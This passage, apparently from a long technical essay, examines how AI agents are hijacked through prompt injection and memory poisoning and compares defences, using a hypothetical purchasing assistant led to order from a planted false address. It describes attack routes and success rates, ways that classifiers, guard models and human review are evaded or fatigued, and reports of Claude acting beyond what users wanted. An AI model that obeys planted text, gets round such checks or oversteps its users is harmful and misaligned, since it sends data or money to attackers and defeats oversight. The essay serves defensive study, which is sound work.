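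The success rates in the TechRadar article come from a different attack, an academic one called MINJA, which planted false records in more than 95 percent of attempts and then achieved the attacker's goal in more than 70 percent. MINJA's attacker types queries into the assistant, so the rates don't apply to an attacker who controls only a web page. The article also mentions a later paper, which points out that MINJA's conditions were idealised.

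Newer studies are closer to the case of the supplier's page. The attack in *Hidden in Memory* (2026) plants memories through outside content alone, without access to the assistant's memory store. *MemoryDojo* (2026), a test published in November, followed planted text over several sessions, from first reading to later use. Attack success varied greatly between memory systems, but none resisted completely, and adapting the planted text to the memory system raised it by about 2 to 31 percent.

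Companies are already trying this for advertising. Microsoft (2026) found websites whose "Summarize with AI" buttons open an assistant with a ready-made prompt that also includes an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. Microsoft counted more than 50 such prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries. The count covers attempts and doesn't measure how many assistants saved the instruction.

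Input sanitisation would stop Forcepoint's example, because the text about the travel firm is hidden, but it would not stop the false ordering address. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) likewise found that existing defences against prompt injection only partly cover memory poisoning. Output sanitisation does little, since the user may never see the note and the later recommendation looks normal.

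The application could treat saving a note as a sensitive action. Forcepoint proposes a selective version, which stores each memory with its source, a risk score and whether the user has confirmed it. The system holds any new memory that contradicts an old one until the user confirms it, and gives extra weight to anything about payments. The false address would trigger a question if the assistant had already saved the real one, but so would a genuine change of address. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) reported in July that no earlier work had tested defences against this route on the latest agents or measured how much those defences reduced the agents' usefulness, so the number of extra questions is unknown.

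Confirmation can make a planted memory more dangerous. A buyer who doesn't recognise the false address may approve the note, and the system then labels it as confirmed by the user. A simpler precaution is never to save addresses or bank details from web pages and to look them up again for each order. This takes a little longer, but the assistant gets the right address once the supplier corrects its page, whereas orders based on a saved note would keep going to the attacker.

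### From one agent to another

A system can also lose track of where planted text came from within a single task, if one agent reads the text and another acts on it. In *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (2025), text in a web page or local file led a group of agents to assemble a profile of the user, including personal details, and send it to the attacker. The attack worked more often when GPT-4o coordinated the group, probably because a more capable model carries out a long series of steps more reliably.

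Suppose the purchasing department has a research agent that reads suppliers' pages and an ordering agent that sends email. The research agent sends the false address to the ordering agent. Because the message is internal, it triggers no approval request. Sending the email does trigger one, but by then the application may list the research agent as the source of the address instead of the supplier's page.

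Asking the buyer to approve every message between agents would remove most of the benefit of using them. The developer could instead restrict the research agent's reports to a fixed form, with fields for the part number, price, ordering address and source page. A request to send contracts would not fit into a field that accepts only a price. The form would also exclude useful remarks, such as a warning that a bearing is about to go out of production. The false address would still pass, but the ordering agent could show the buyer which page it came from.

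## Combining the defences, and replacing some human approvals with automatic checks

A developer who uses both sanitisation and confirmation might expect their effects to multiply. Suppose the sanitiser misses 10 percent of attacks and the buyer approves 10 percent of the bad requests that result. Only 1 percent of attacks should then get past both. The full calculation is

$$P(\text{both miss}) = P(\text{sanitiser misses}) \times P(\text{buyer misses} \mid \text{sanitiser missed})$$

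where the last term is the buyer's miss rate on the attacks that the sanitiser let through. The answer is 1 percent only if those attacks are no harder for the buyer than the rest.

### Attacks that both layers miss

In a hypothetical set of 100 attacks on the purchasing assistant, 90 are hidden requests to email the contract folder and ten are false ordering addresses in visible text. The sanitiser removes all 90 hidden requests. The buyer would also have refused them, because emailing contracts to a stranger looks wrong. But the sanitiser treats the false addresses as normal text, and the orders look normal to the buyer, so all ten get through. The two defences together therefore miss 10 percent of the attacks, the same as either one alone.

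Anthropic's 1,053 testers and an automatic classifier showed a milder overlap in the dangerous commands they missed. The testers refused 14.6 percent of the dangerous commands that the classifier blocked, but only 5.2 percent (6 of 116) of those it allowed. If the two had made their mistakes independently, the testers would have refused about 16 of those 116. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, so the commands that the classifier missed were probably harder for people to spot too.

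One layer of defence can also make people less careful in another. Yan's results for requests that a model had already screened are weak evidence of this.

Combining defences adds the most protection when they rely on different evidence. The sanitiser examines markup and the buyer examines an email, so a program that checked addresses against the company's records would add a third kind of evidence.

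### Repeated attempts

Multiplying miss rates also gives the result for only one attempt. If a reviewer catches 90 percent of bad requests and each decision is independent, the chance of approving at least one of ten is

$$1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 0.65$$

If 1 percent of attacks get past both HTML sanitisation and human review, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

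Real attempts are only partly independent, as the figures for Claude Opus 4.5 showed. Anthropic reports in *The ways we contain Claude across products* (2026) that attacks on the newer Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1 percent of the time on a single attempt and 5 to 6 percent after 100 adaptive attempts. If the attempts had been independent, the success rate after 100 would have been about 9.5 percent.

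A hijacked agent can also repeat a request many times within one task, and a person who has to refuse every version may eventually approve one. A fixed rule in code that forbids emails to a certain address will block them however many times the agent tries.

### Checks outside the model

A deterministic policy check is code outside the model that permits or blocks a tool call by fixed rules. Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026), in *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, compared four increasingly strict versions. The simplest lists the tools the agent may use. The next also checks the arguments of each call, such as the recipient of an email, and a hardened version checks them more thoroughly. The strictest version is task-bound: it permits only the actions that the user's request calls for, and it also stops confidential data from leaving the system.

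For the purchasing assistant, a tool list would permit any email, while a task-bound check might permit only one email to the supplier's recorded address, with an order form attached and nothing from the contract folder.

Aljumaily and colleagues tried 33 versions of forbidden calls against each check. The tool list would have let through 27, the simple argument check 18, the hardened one 6 and the task-bound one 1. The effectiveness of fixed rules therefore depends on the code that applies them. The simple and hardened argument checks performed equally well against simulated attackers who did not vary their calls, so a test without such variation would not have revealed the difference.

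They then simulated 13 tasks with 12 tools, including tools for reading email, writing files and changing industrial settings. A separate program checked whether each action was authorised. Each tool had a severity score out of 10, with writing a file scoring 3, sending an email 5 and changing a configuration 9. Sending out confidential data scored 10 whatever the tool. Actions scoring 8 or more counted as severe.

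In the hardest simulation, the attacker fully controlled the model, which followed every planted instruction and tried every available attack. Harm is the score of the worst action in each run, averaged over all runs.

| Defence | Runs with a severe action | Average harm | Approval requests per harmless task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings and an injection detector | 100% | 10.00 | 0 |
| Human review with taint tracking | 100% | 10.00 | 0.60 |
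| Tool list | 62% | 7.08 | 0 |
| Tool list, review and taint tracking | 54% | 5.92 | 0.57 |
| Hardened argument checks | 8% | 2.92 | 0 |
| Hardened checks, review and taint tracking | 2% | 1.70 | 0.56 |
| Task-bound checks | 0% | 0.69 | 0 |
| Task-bound checks, review of severe actions | 0% | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| Task-bound checks, review and taint tracking | 0% | 0.26 | 0.57 |

Human review with taint tracking did no better than no defence, while task-bound checks allowed no severe actions. Aljumaily and colleagues acknowledge that the task-bound result is partly built into the test, because the rules permitted the same actions that the judging program counted as authorised. A real developer has to write the rules without a perfect list of authorised actions.

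The remaining harm came from false content in permitted actions, such as an untrue statement in a report the user had asked for. Checking arguments cannot prevent this. The harm score was low because it depended on which tool the agent used, not on what it wrote. For example, an order sent to a false address would score 5 whether it was for $50 or $50,000.

### The simulated reviewer and the approval cap

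The result for human review depends on an assumed reviewer, who catches a bad request with probability

$$h = 0.9 \times \max(0.3,\; 1 - 0.3L) \times 0.93^{k}$$

L is the average number of approval requests in a harmless task and represents reviewer fatigue. The count k includes the attacker's earlier attempts and the requests already made in the same run. Each one makes the reviewer 7 percent less likely to catch the next bad request. When L is 0.60, the reviewer catches 74 percent of bad requests at first and 36 percent when k reaches 10.

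These numbers are guesses, and the starting value is generous compared with the 17 percent that Anthropic's testers refused early in a session. However, the conclusion doesn't depend much on fatigue, because severe actions still occurred in 92.6 percent of runs with both kinds of decline switched off. A constant 10 percent miss rate would produce about that result after 25 independent requests.

The obvious remedy is an approval cap, under which the application automatically refuses anything that needs approval once the agent has asked a set number of times in a task. With human review and taint tracking but no policy checks, a cap of one request reduced the share of runs with a severe action from 100 to 17 percent. Caps of two, four and eight gave 37, 73 and 98 percent.

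A cap on approvals blocks few harmless tasks if those tasks need few approvals. The cap of one lowered the share of harmless tasks completed from 99.5 to 95.4 percent, and the cap of two barely changed it. A buyer's order might need one approval for a new address and another for an unusually large amount, so a cap of two per order would be reasonable. An attacker could use up the cap to block a real order, but the buyer would notice that the order had not gone out and could send it by hand.

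### What taint-triggered review adds

In the simulation, asking a person about every severe action added no protection to task-bound checks, because the checks had already blocked all the unauthorised ones. Taint-triggered review also asks a person about less severe actions if the agent has read untrusted content. Adding it reduced average harm from 0.69 to 0.26, because the reviewer saw permitted actions whose content might be false, but it raised the number of requests per harmless task from 0.31 to 0.57.

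Taint tracking can fail, for example when software loses the label on a piece of text. When it failed completely, average harm returned to 0.69 but went no higher, because the task-bound checks still worked. To reduce the number of approval requests, a developer might stop asking about actions scoring 8 or 9 in sessions that contain no untrusted content, but this relies on taint tracking to identify those sessions. With the hardened checks, which are weaker than the task-bound ones, this change raised the share of runs with severe actions from 1.7 to 7.7 percent when taint tracking failed.

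Incomplete rules are probably a more common problem. When each rule had only an 80 percent chance of being present, average harm under task-bound checks rose from 0.69 to 1.62. With these gaps, adding human review of severe actions did help, lowering average harm to 1.36, and taint-triggered review lowered it further to 0.80. Anthropic notes that more capable models are also better at finding ways around restrictions that nobody thought to write down, so a developer can't easily anticipate every gap.

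### The tests with real models

Aljumaily and colleagues also ran the 13 tasks with two real models, Qwen2.5 1.5B and 7B, using 156 attack runs for each model and defence. The table shows how often the model proposed the attacker's action and how often the system carried it out.

| Defence | 1.5B proposed | 1.5B carried out | 7B proposed | 7B carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 66% | 86% | 86% |
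| Warning in the prompt | 65% | 65% | 55% | 55% |
| Marked text and a detector | 12% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Hardened argument checks | 67% | 9% | 81% | 22% |
| Task-bound checks | 64% | 1% | 84% | 8% |
| Task-bound checks, marked text and a detector | 12% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The task-bound checks barely changed what the models proposed but blocked most of it. Every attack that got through came from one task, in which the planted text was an instruction to include a false statement in a report the agent was supposed to write. The larger model followed this instruction in all 12 runs of that task. As with the false address on the supplier's page, the action was permitted and only its content was wrong.

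The detector did much better than assumed in the simulation, where a persistent attacker would always defeat it eventually. Aljumaily and colleagues calculated that its failure rate with the 7B model would stay at zero even over ten attempts. But they used a fixed set of attacks, so the result is weak evidence of how the detector would perform against an attacker who adapts to it. The smaller model also completed fewer harmless tasks, falling from 71 percent with task-bound checks alone to 44 percent with the marked text and detector added.

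A separate measurement on the 1.5B model contradicted another assumption, that supposedly stronger attacks would work more often. The model obeyed 50 percent of attacks with one kind of wording, but 4 percent or less of those with supposedly stronger wordings. The comparison of the policy checks still holds after these corrections because the checks don't depend on why a model proposes an action. The figures for human review, taint tracking and approval caps come only from simulation, and no test used a large commercial model.

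### FIDES and CaMeL

To enforce task-bound rules, a system must reliably identify which data influenced an action. FIDES and CaMeL do this with information-flow control, a strict form of taint tracking. Each piece of data carries one label for whether its source is trusted and another for who may read it. Data derived from several pieces takes the most restrictive label of each kind, so a summary of a trusted note and an untrusted web page is untrusted.

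*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes two rules that cover most cases. The first permits a consequential action only if untrusted data did not influence the agent's decision to take it. The second permits data to leave only if every recipient is allowed to read it, which would stop the agent from emailing a contract to a stranger.

If the planning model reads the supplier's page directly, everything it decides afterwards counts as untrusted. Both systems avoid this by storing the page in a variable, a named container that the planning model can pass to tools without seeing its contents. When a buyer asks for an order, the planning model can have a separate model with no tools extract the address from the page, then put the address into the email's recipient field without seeing it. The planning model never reads the hidden request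 for contracts, so the request can't make it call a tool.

The false address would still end up in the recipient field, but it would be labelled untrusted. If the rules require a trusted recipient, the application can stop and ask the buyer. This is the most useful moment to ask, since the address is the only suspicious part of the order.

In CaMeL, the plan can't depend on what tools return during the task. FIDES lets the planning model open a variable if necessary, but the session then becomes untrusted and allows fewer actions. Aljumaily and colleagues report that CaMeL solved 77 percent of AgentDojo tasks with provable security, compared with 84 percent for an undefended system.

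### Counting approvals

Kolluri and colleagues argue that comparisons like this make strict defences look worse than they are. In practice, an ordinary agent with consequential tools usually stops to ask a person, while the usual score for a strict defence gives it no credit for actions that a person could approve. They propose two measures of autonomy, meaning how much an agent can do safely without asking. For task i, let v be the number of tool calls that break a rule and therefore need human approval. Then

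$$\text{approval load} = \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{completed}} v_i, \qquad \mathrm{TCR@}k = \frac{\left|\{\, i \in \text{completed} : v_i \le k \,\}\right|}{n}$$

where n is the number of tasks. TCR@0 is the share of tasks that the agent completes without any approval.

They also built an agent called Prudentia on top of FIDES, which several of them had helped to create. Prudentia tells the planning model the rules and labels, so the model can avoid actions that would need approval. The model must also justify opening a variable and list the actions it plans to take afterwards.

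They tested four agents on AgentDojo, repeating each experiment five times. These are the results with OpenAI's o3-mini model.

| Agent | Approval load | Tasks completed without approval |
|---|---|---|
| Asks about every consequential action | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| Adds labels and rules | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | about 17 | 59.1% |

Labels and rules alone removed a third of the requests without reducing the number of tasks completed. Prudentia's advantage over FIDES was larger with another model, o4-mini, where the load fell from 36.8 to 19.2. However, Prudentia completed fewer of those tasks than FIDES, 73.2 percent compared with 75.7 percent. The load counts only completed tasks, so an agent can lower it slightly by failing more often.

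On WASP, a set of browser tasks with planted instructions, Prudentia needed no approvals and no attack succeeded. The ordinary agent would have needed between 1.0 and 3.7 approvals per task on average, and attacks diverted it in 15 to 61 percent of cases, depending on the model and website. But the tasks were only to post a comment or upvote a post, which the agent could do without reading the untrusted text, while a purchasing assistant often has to use such text.

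Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse a document, which changes its label to trusted. If a harmless email contains a list of ten jobs, one endorsement replaces ten separate approvals. This is convenient but makes that one decision much more important. A buyer who endorsed the supplier's page would also mark the false address as trusted.

The experiments had no human reviewers. Kolluri and colleagues assumed that a person would approve legitimate requests and stop malicious ones, so they measured how many decisions people would face but didn't measure how well they would make them. They also limit their claim to security. Information-flow control can't replace human approval for every purpose, because the model may still have misunderstood the user even when a rule establishes that untrusted data didn't influence an action.

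### Claude Code's auto mode

Fixed rules are hard to write for a coding agent because the same command can be routine in one project and disastrous in another. Auto mode, which Anthropic introduced in March 2026, instead relies on a language model, the classifier that Anthropic later compared with its testers.

Fixed rules allow file reads and searches without running the classifier, as well as edits inside the project, which the user can reverse. The classifier judges shell commands, web requests, calls to outside services and changes to files outside the project. It uses more than 20 default rules against actions such as destroying data, sending internal information out and weakening security, along with a description of the services the user trusts.

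The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. According to Anthropic, this prevents the agent from talking the classifier into a bad decision. It also keeps planted text in a web page from reaching the classifier directly. A quick first stage tends towards blocking, and a slower second stage reconsiders what the first flags. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can look for a safer approach. After three refusals in a row or 20 in a session, the system hands control back to the user, which limits repeated attempts much as an approval cap does.

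Anthropic tested the classifier on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, and it missed 17 percent. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 9 to 30 percent. The classifier blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 ordinary tool calls and missed 5.7 percent of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data. In most of the real misses that Anthropic examined, it detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to.

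Without the second stage, the classifier would have missed only 6.6 percent of the overreaching actions, but it would have blocked 8.5 percent of ordinary calls, which would have made it very tiresome to use.

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, independently tested auto mode and found a smaller benefit. Harm occurred in 14.8 percent of coding tasks with auto mode and 19.7 percent without any approval. They ran the classifier on an OpenAI model and used a Chinese model as the agent, so the figures may not match what Anthropic's customers get. Their own system runs each command in an isolated copy of the project and judges the command by its effects, which reduced the harm rate to 6.7 percent.

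### Does auto mode stop planted instructions?

Auto mode also has a separate detector that checks tool results for planted instructions before the agent reads them, and adds a warning if it finds any. Anthropic argues that the detector and the classifier protect better together, because an attacker has to get past the detector, hijack the agent and then get an action accepted by the classifier, which doesn't see the planted text. This is a sensible way to make the two layers fail on different attacks. However, Anthropic doesn't report how often both fail together, and a false address could pass both without containing an instruction or producing an unusual action.

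In July 2026 Trajectory Labs tested the products on Anthropic's behalf, using 72 injection scenarios repeated ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. Attempts succeeded 5.83 percent of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's rival coding agent, Codex, with its equivalent feature, Auto-review.

The absence of successful attacks in auto mode is weaker evidence for auto mode than it seems, because the Claude models also resisted 99.91 percent of attacks with approvals and extra safeguards switched off. If that average covers the same three models, only two of 2,160 attempts succeeded without those protections. The Codex result is better evidence that an automatic reviewer can help, since GPT-5.6 Sol's attack success rate fell from 19.03 percent with full access to 5.83 percent with Auto-review.

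Trajectory Labs had developed the attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model, so they were not adaptive attacks on auto mode. The ten repetitions also make the sample look larger than it is. If the 72 scenarios were a random sample, zero successes would still be consistent with attacks working in up to 4 percent of scenarios. In August, *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (Willison, 2026) reported that an outside researcher had found an injection and said it worked 80 percent of the time.

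Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3 percent of manually approved sessions and 2.4 percent of auto mode sessions. However, a model graded the harm, and because people chose their own settings, the difference may partly reflect who used each mode.

### Drawing the boundary first

OpenAI's Auto-review starts from a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits which files and network addresses the coding agent can reach. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 could run within the sandbox, so they needed no review. A separate agent reviewed the other 720 and refused seven. The coding agent then found a safer route in four cases and stopped to ask the user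 in three.

Auto-review can reduce 720 interruptions to three, but the sandbox boundary accounts for most of that reduction. If too many routine actions need review, OpenAI's *Auto-review* advises developers to adjust the sandbox before teaching the reviewer to approve more. InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026) reports that Anthropic similarly favours fixed limits on files, networks and program execution over relying only on permission prompts or safeguards in the model.

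In OpenAI's artificial tests, Auto-review refused 90.3 percent of overreaching actions and 99.3 percent of actions from three types of prompt injection. The second figure falls to 90.2 percent when the test includes destructive deletions and data tampering, although Trębacz and colleagues considered many of those misses minor. They warn that Auto-review does not guarantee security and report that testers had misled it into approving commands.

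A similar classifier would probably stop the purchasing assistant from emailing contracts to a stranger, because the buyer asked only for an order. It would be less likely to catch the false address, because a classifier that isn't given tool results can't distinguish an address in the company's records from one on a web page. Anthropic accepts this limitation to keep planted text out of the classifier's input. Taint tracking could label the address with its source without showing the classifier any of the page.

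### Asking only when a guard model objects

Another way to reduce interruptions is to have a model check for attacks and ask the user only when it finds one. *WebAgentGuard* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2026) presents a guard model for agents that use web pages. At each step, the guard examines the page's text, a screenshot and the user's request while the agent works out its next action. If the guard finds no attack, the action runs. Otherwise, the user decides whether to allow the action, and a refusal ends the task.

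Unlike auto mode's classifier, WebAgentGuard checks the page rather than the proposed action, so it could interrupt the user over a planted instruction that the agent would have ignored. It also has to process the untrusted text, so an attacker can include instructions aimed at WebAgentGuard itself.

Chen and colleagues trained the guard on artificial websites made by GPT-5, half of them with planted instructions. The larger version detected 98.4 percent of attacks on similar pages and 88 to 94 percent on three outside test sets. In tests with complete agents, the guard lowered the attack success rate from 17–37 percent to at most 1.7 percent for an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and from at least 84 percent to zero for one using Gemini 2.0 Pro. The guard took 3.2 seconds per page, less than the agents needed to choose an action, so it added no waiting time.

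The guard was trained on pages with planted instructions that came from a general collection of tasks and were mostly unrelated to what the user wanted. A false ordering address is a different problem, and these tests give no evidence that the guard would detect it.

False alarms could also become a burden. On popular websites with fake pop-ups, the guard wrongly flagged about 8 percent of clean pages, judging by the reported scores. At that rate, a purchasing assistant that opened 50 pages a day would ask the buyer about four harmless ones, while real attacks might be months apart. These conditions encourage the cry-wolf effect. Auto mode instead sends false alarms back to the agent first.

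The guard slightly reduced the number of ordinary shopping and map tasks that agents completed. Part of the loss was recovered by letting a user confirm once that a wrongly flagged page was safe, after which the task continued. But this user was simulated and always recognised a false alarm, so the test doesn't show whether a real person would also recognise a true alarm.

### Keeping people on high-stakes actions

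Anthropic describes auto mode's 17 percent miss rate as a substantial improvement for people who had switched approvals off, but arguably a step backwards for those who checked every action carefully. The company therefore still recommends human review for high-stakes infrastructure. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, no Claude Code mode automatically approves tools that a user or organisation has explicitly set to require human approval, and rules that forbid an action apply in every mode.

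There are good reasons for this beyond the classifier's error rate. A person may know something that isn't in any record, for example that a supplier's manager said last week the company was not moving. A person can also notice that an order is authorised but foolish, which a security rule isn't designed to detect. When the possible loss is large enough, even a modest chance of catching a mistake can justify a few minutes of work.

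The main objection to human approval is that people miss so many dangerous requests. This is a strong argument against asking them to approve every action, but a weaker one against asking about a few well-chosen actions. In the earlier example, misdirected orders cost the company an average of $2 per order. If an automatic check stops 90 percent of them, the remaining loss is 20 cents per order, so a 50-cent review of every order would cost more than it saved, even with a perfect reviewer.

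Now suppose the company asks the buyer only when the address differs from its records, which happens in one order in 100, and that all the remaining bad orders are in this group. The expected loss is then $20 for each order reviewed:

$$\frac{\$0.20}{0.01} = \$20$$

A 50-cent review pays for itself if the buyer catches at least 2.5 percent of the bad orders. Even a buyer who did only as well as Anthropic's testers would save the company about $2.70 per review.

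With so few orders to review, the company could check each one much more carefully. The application could show the old address next to the new one and name the page the new one came from. It could also require the buyer to phone the supplier on a number already in the company's records, instead of showing another approve button. For a new supplier, the buyer would need to get the number from somewhere other than the supplier's page.
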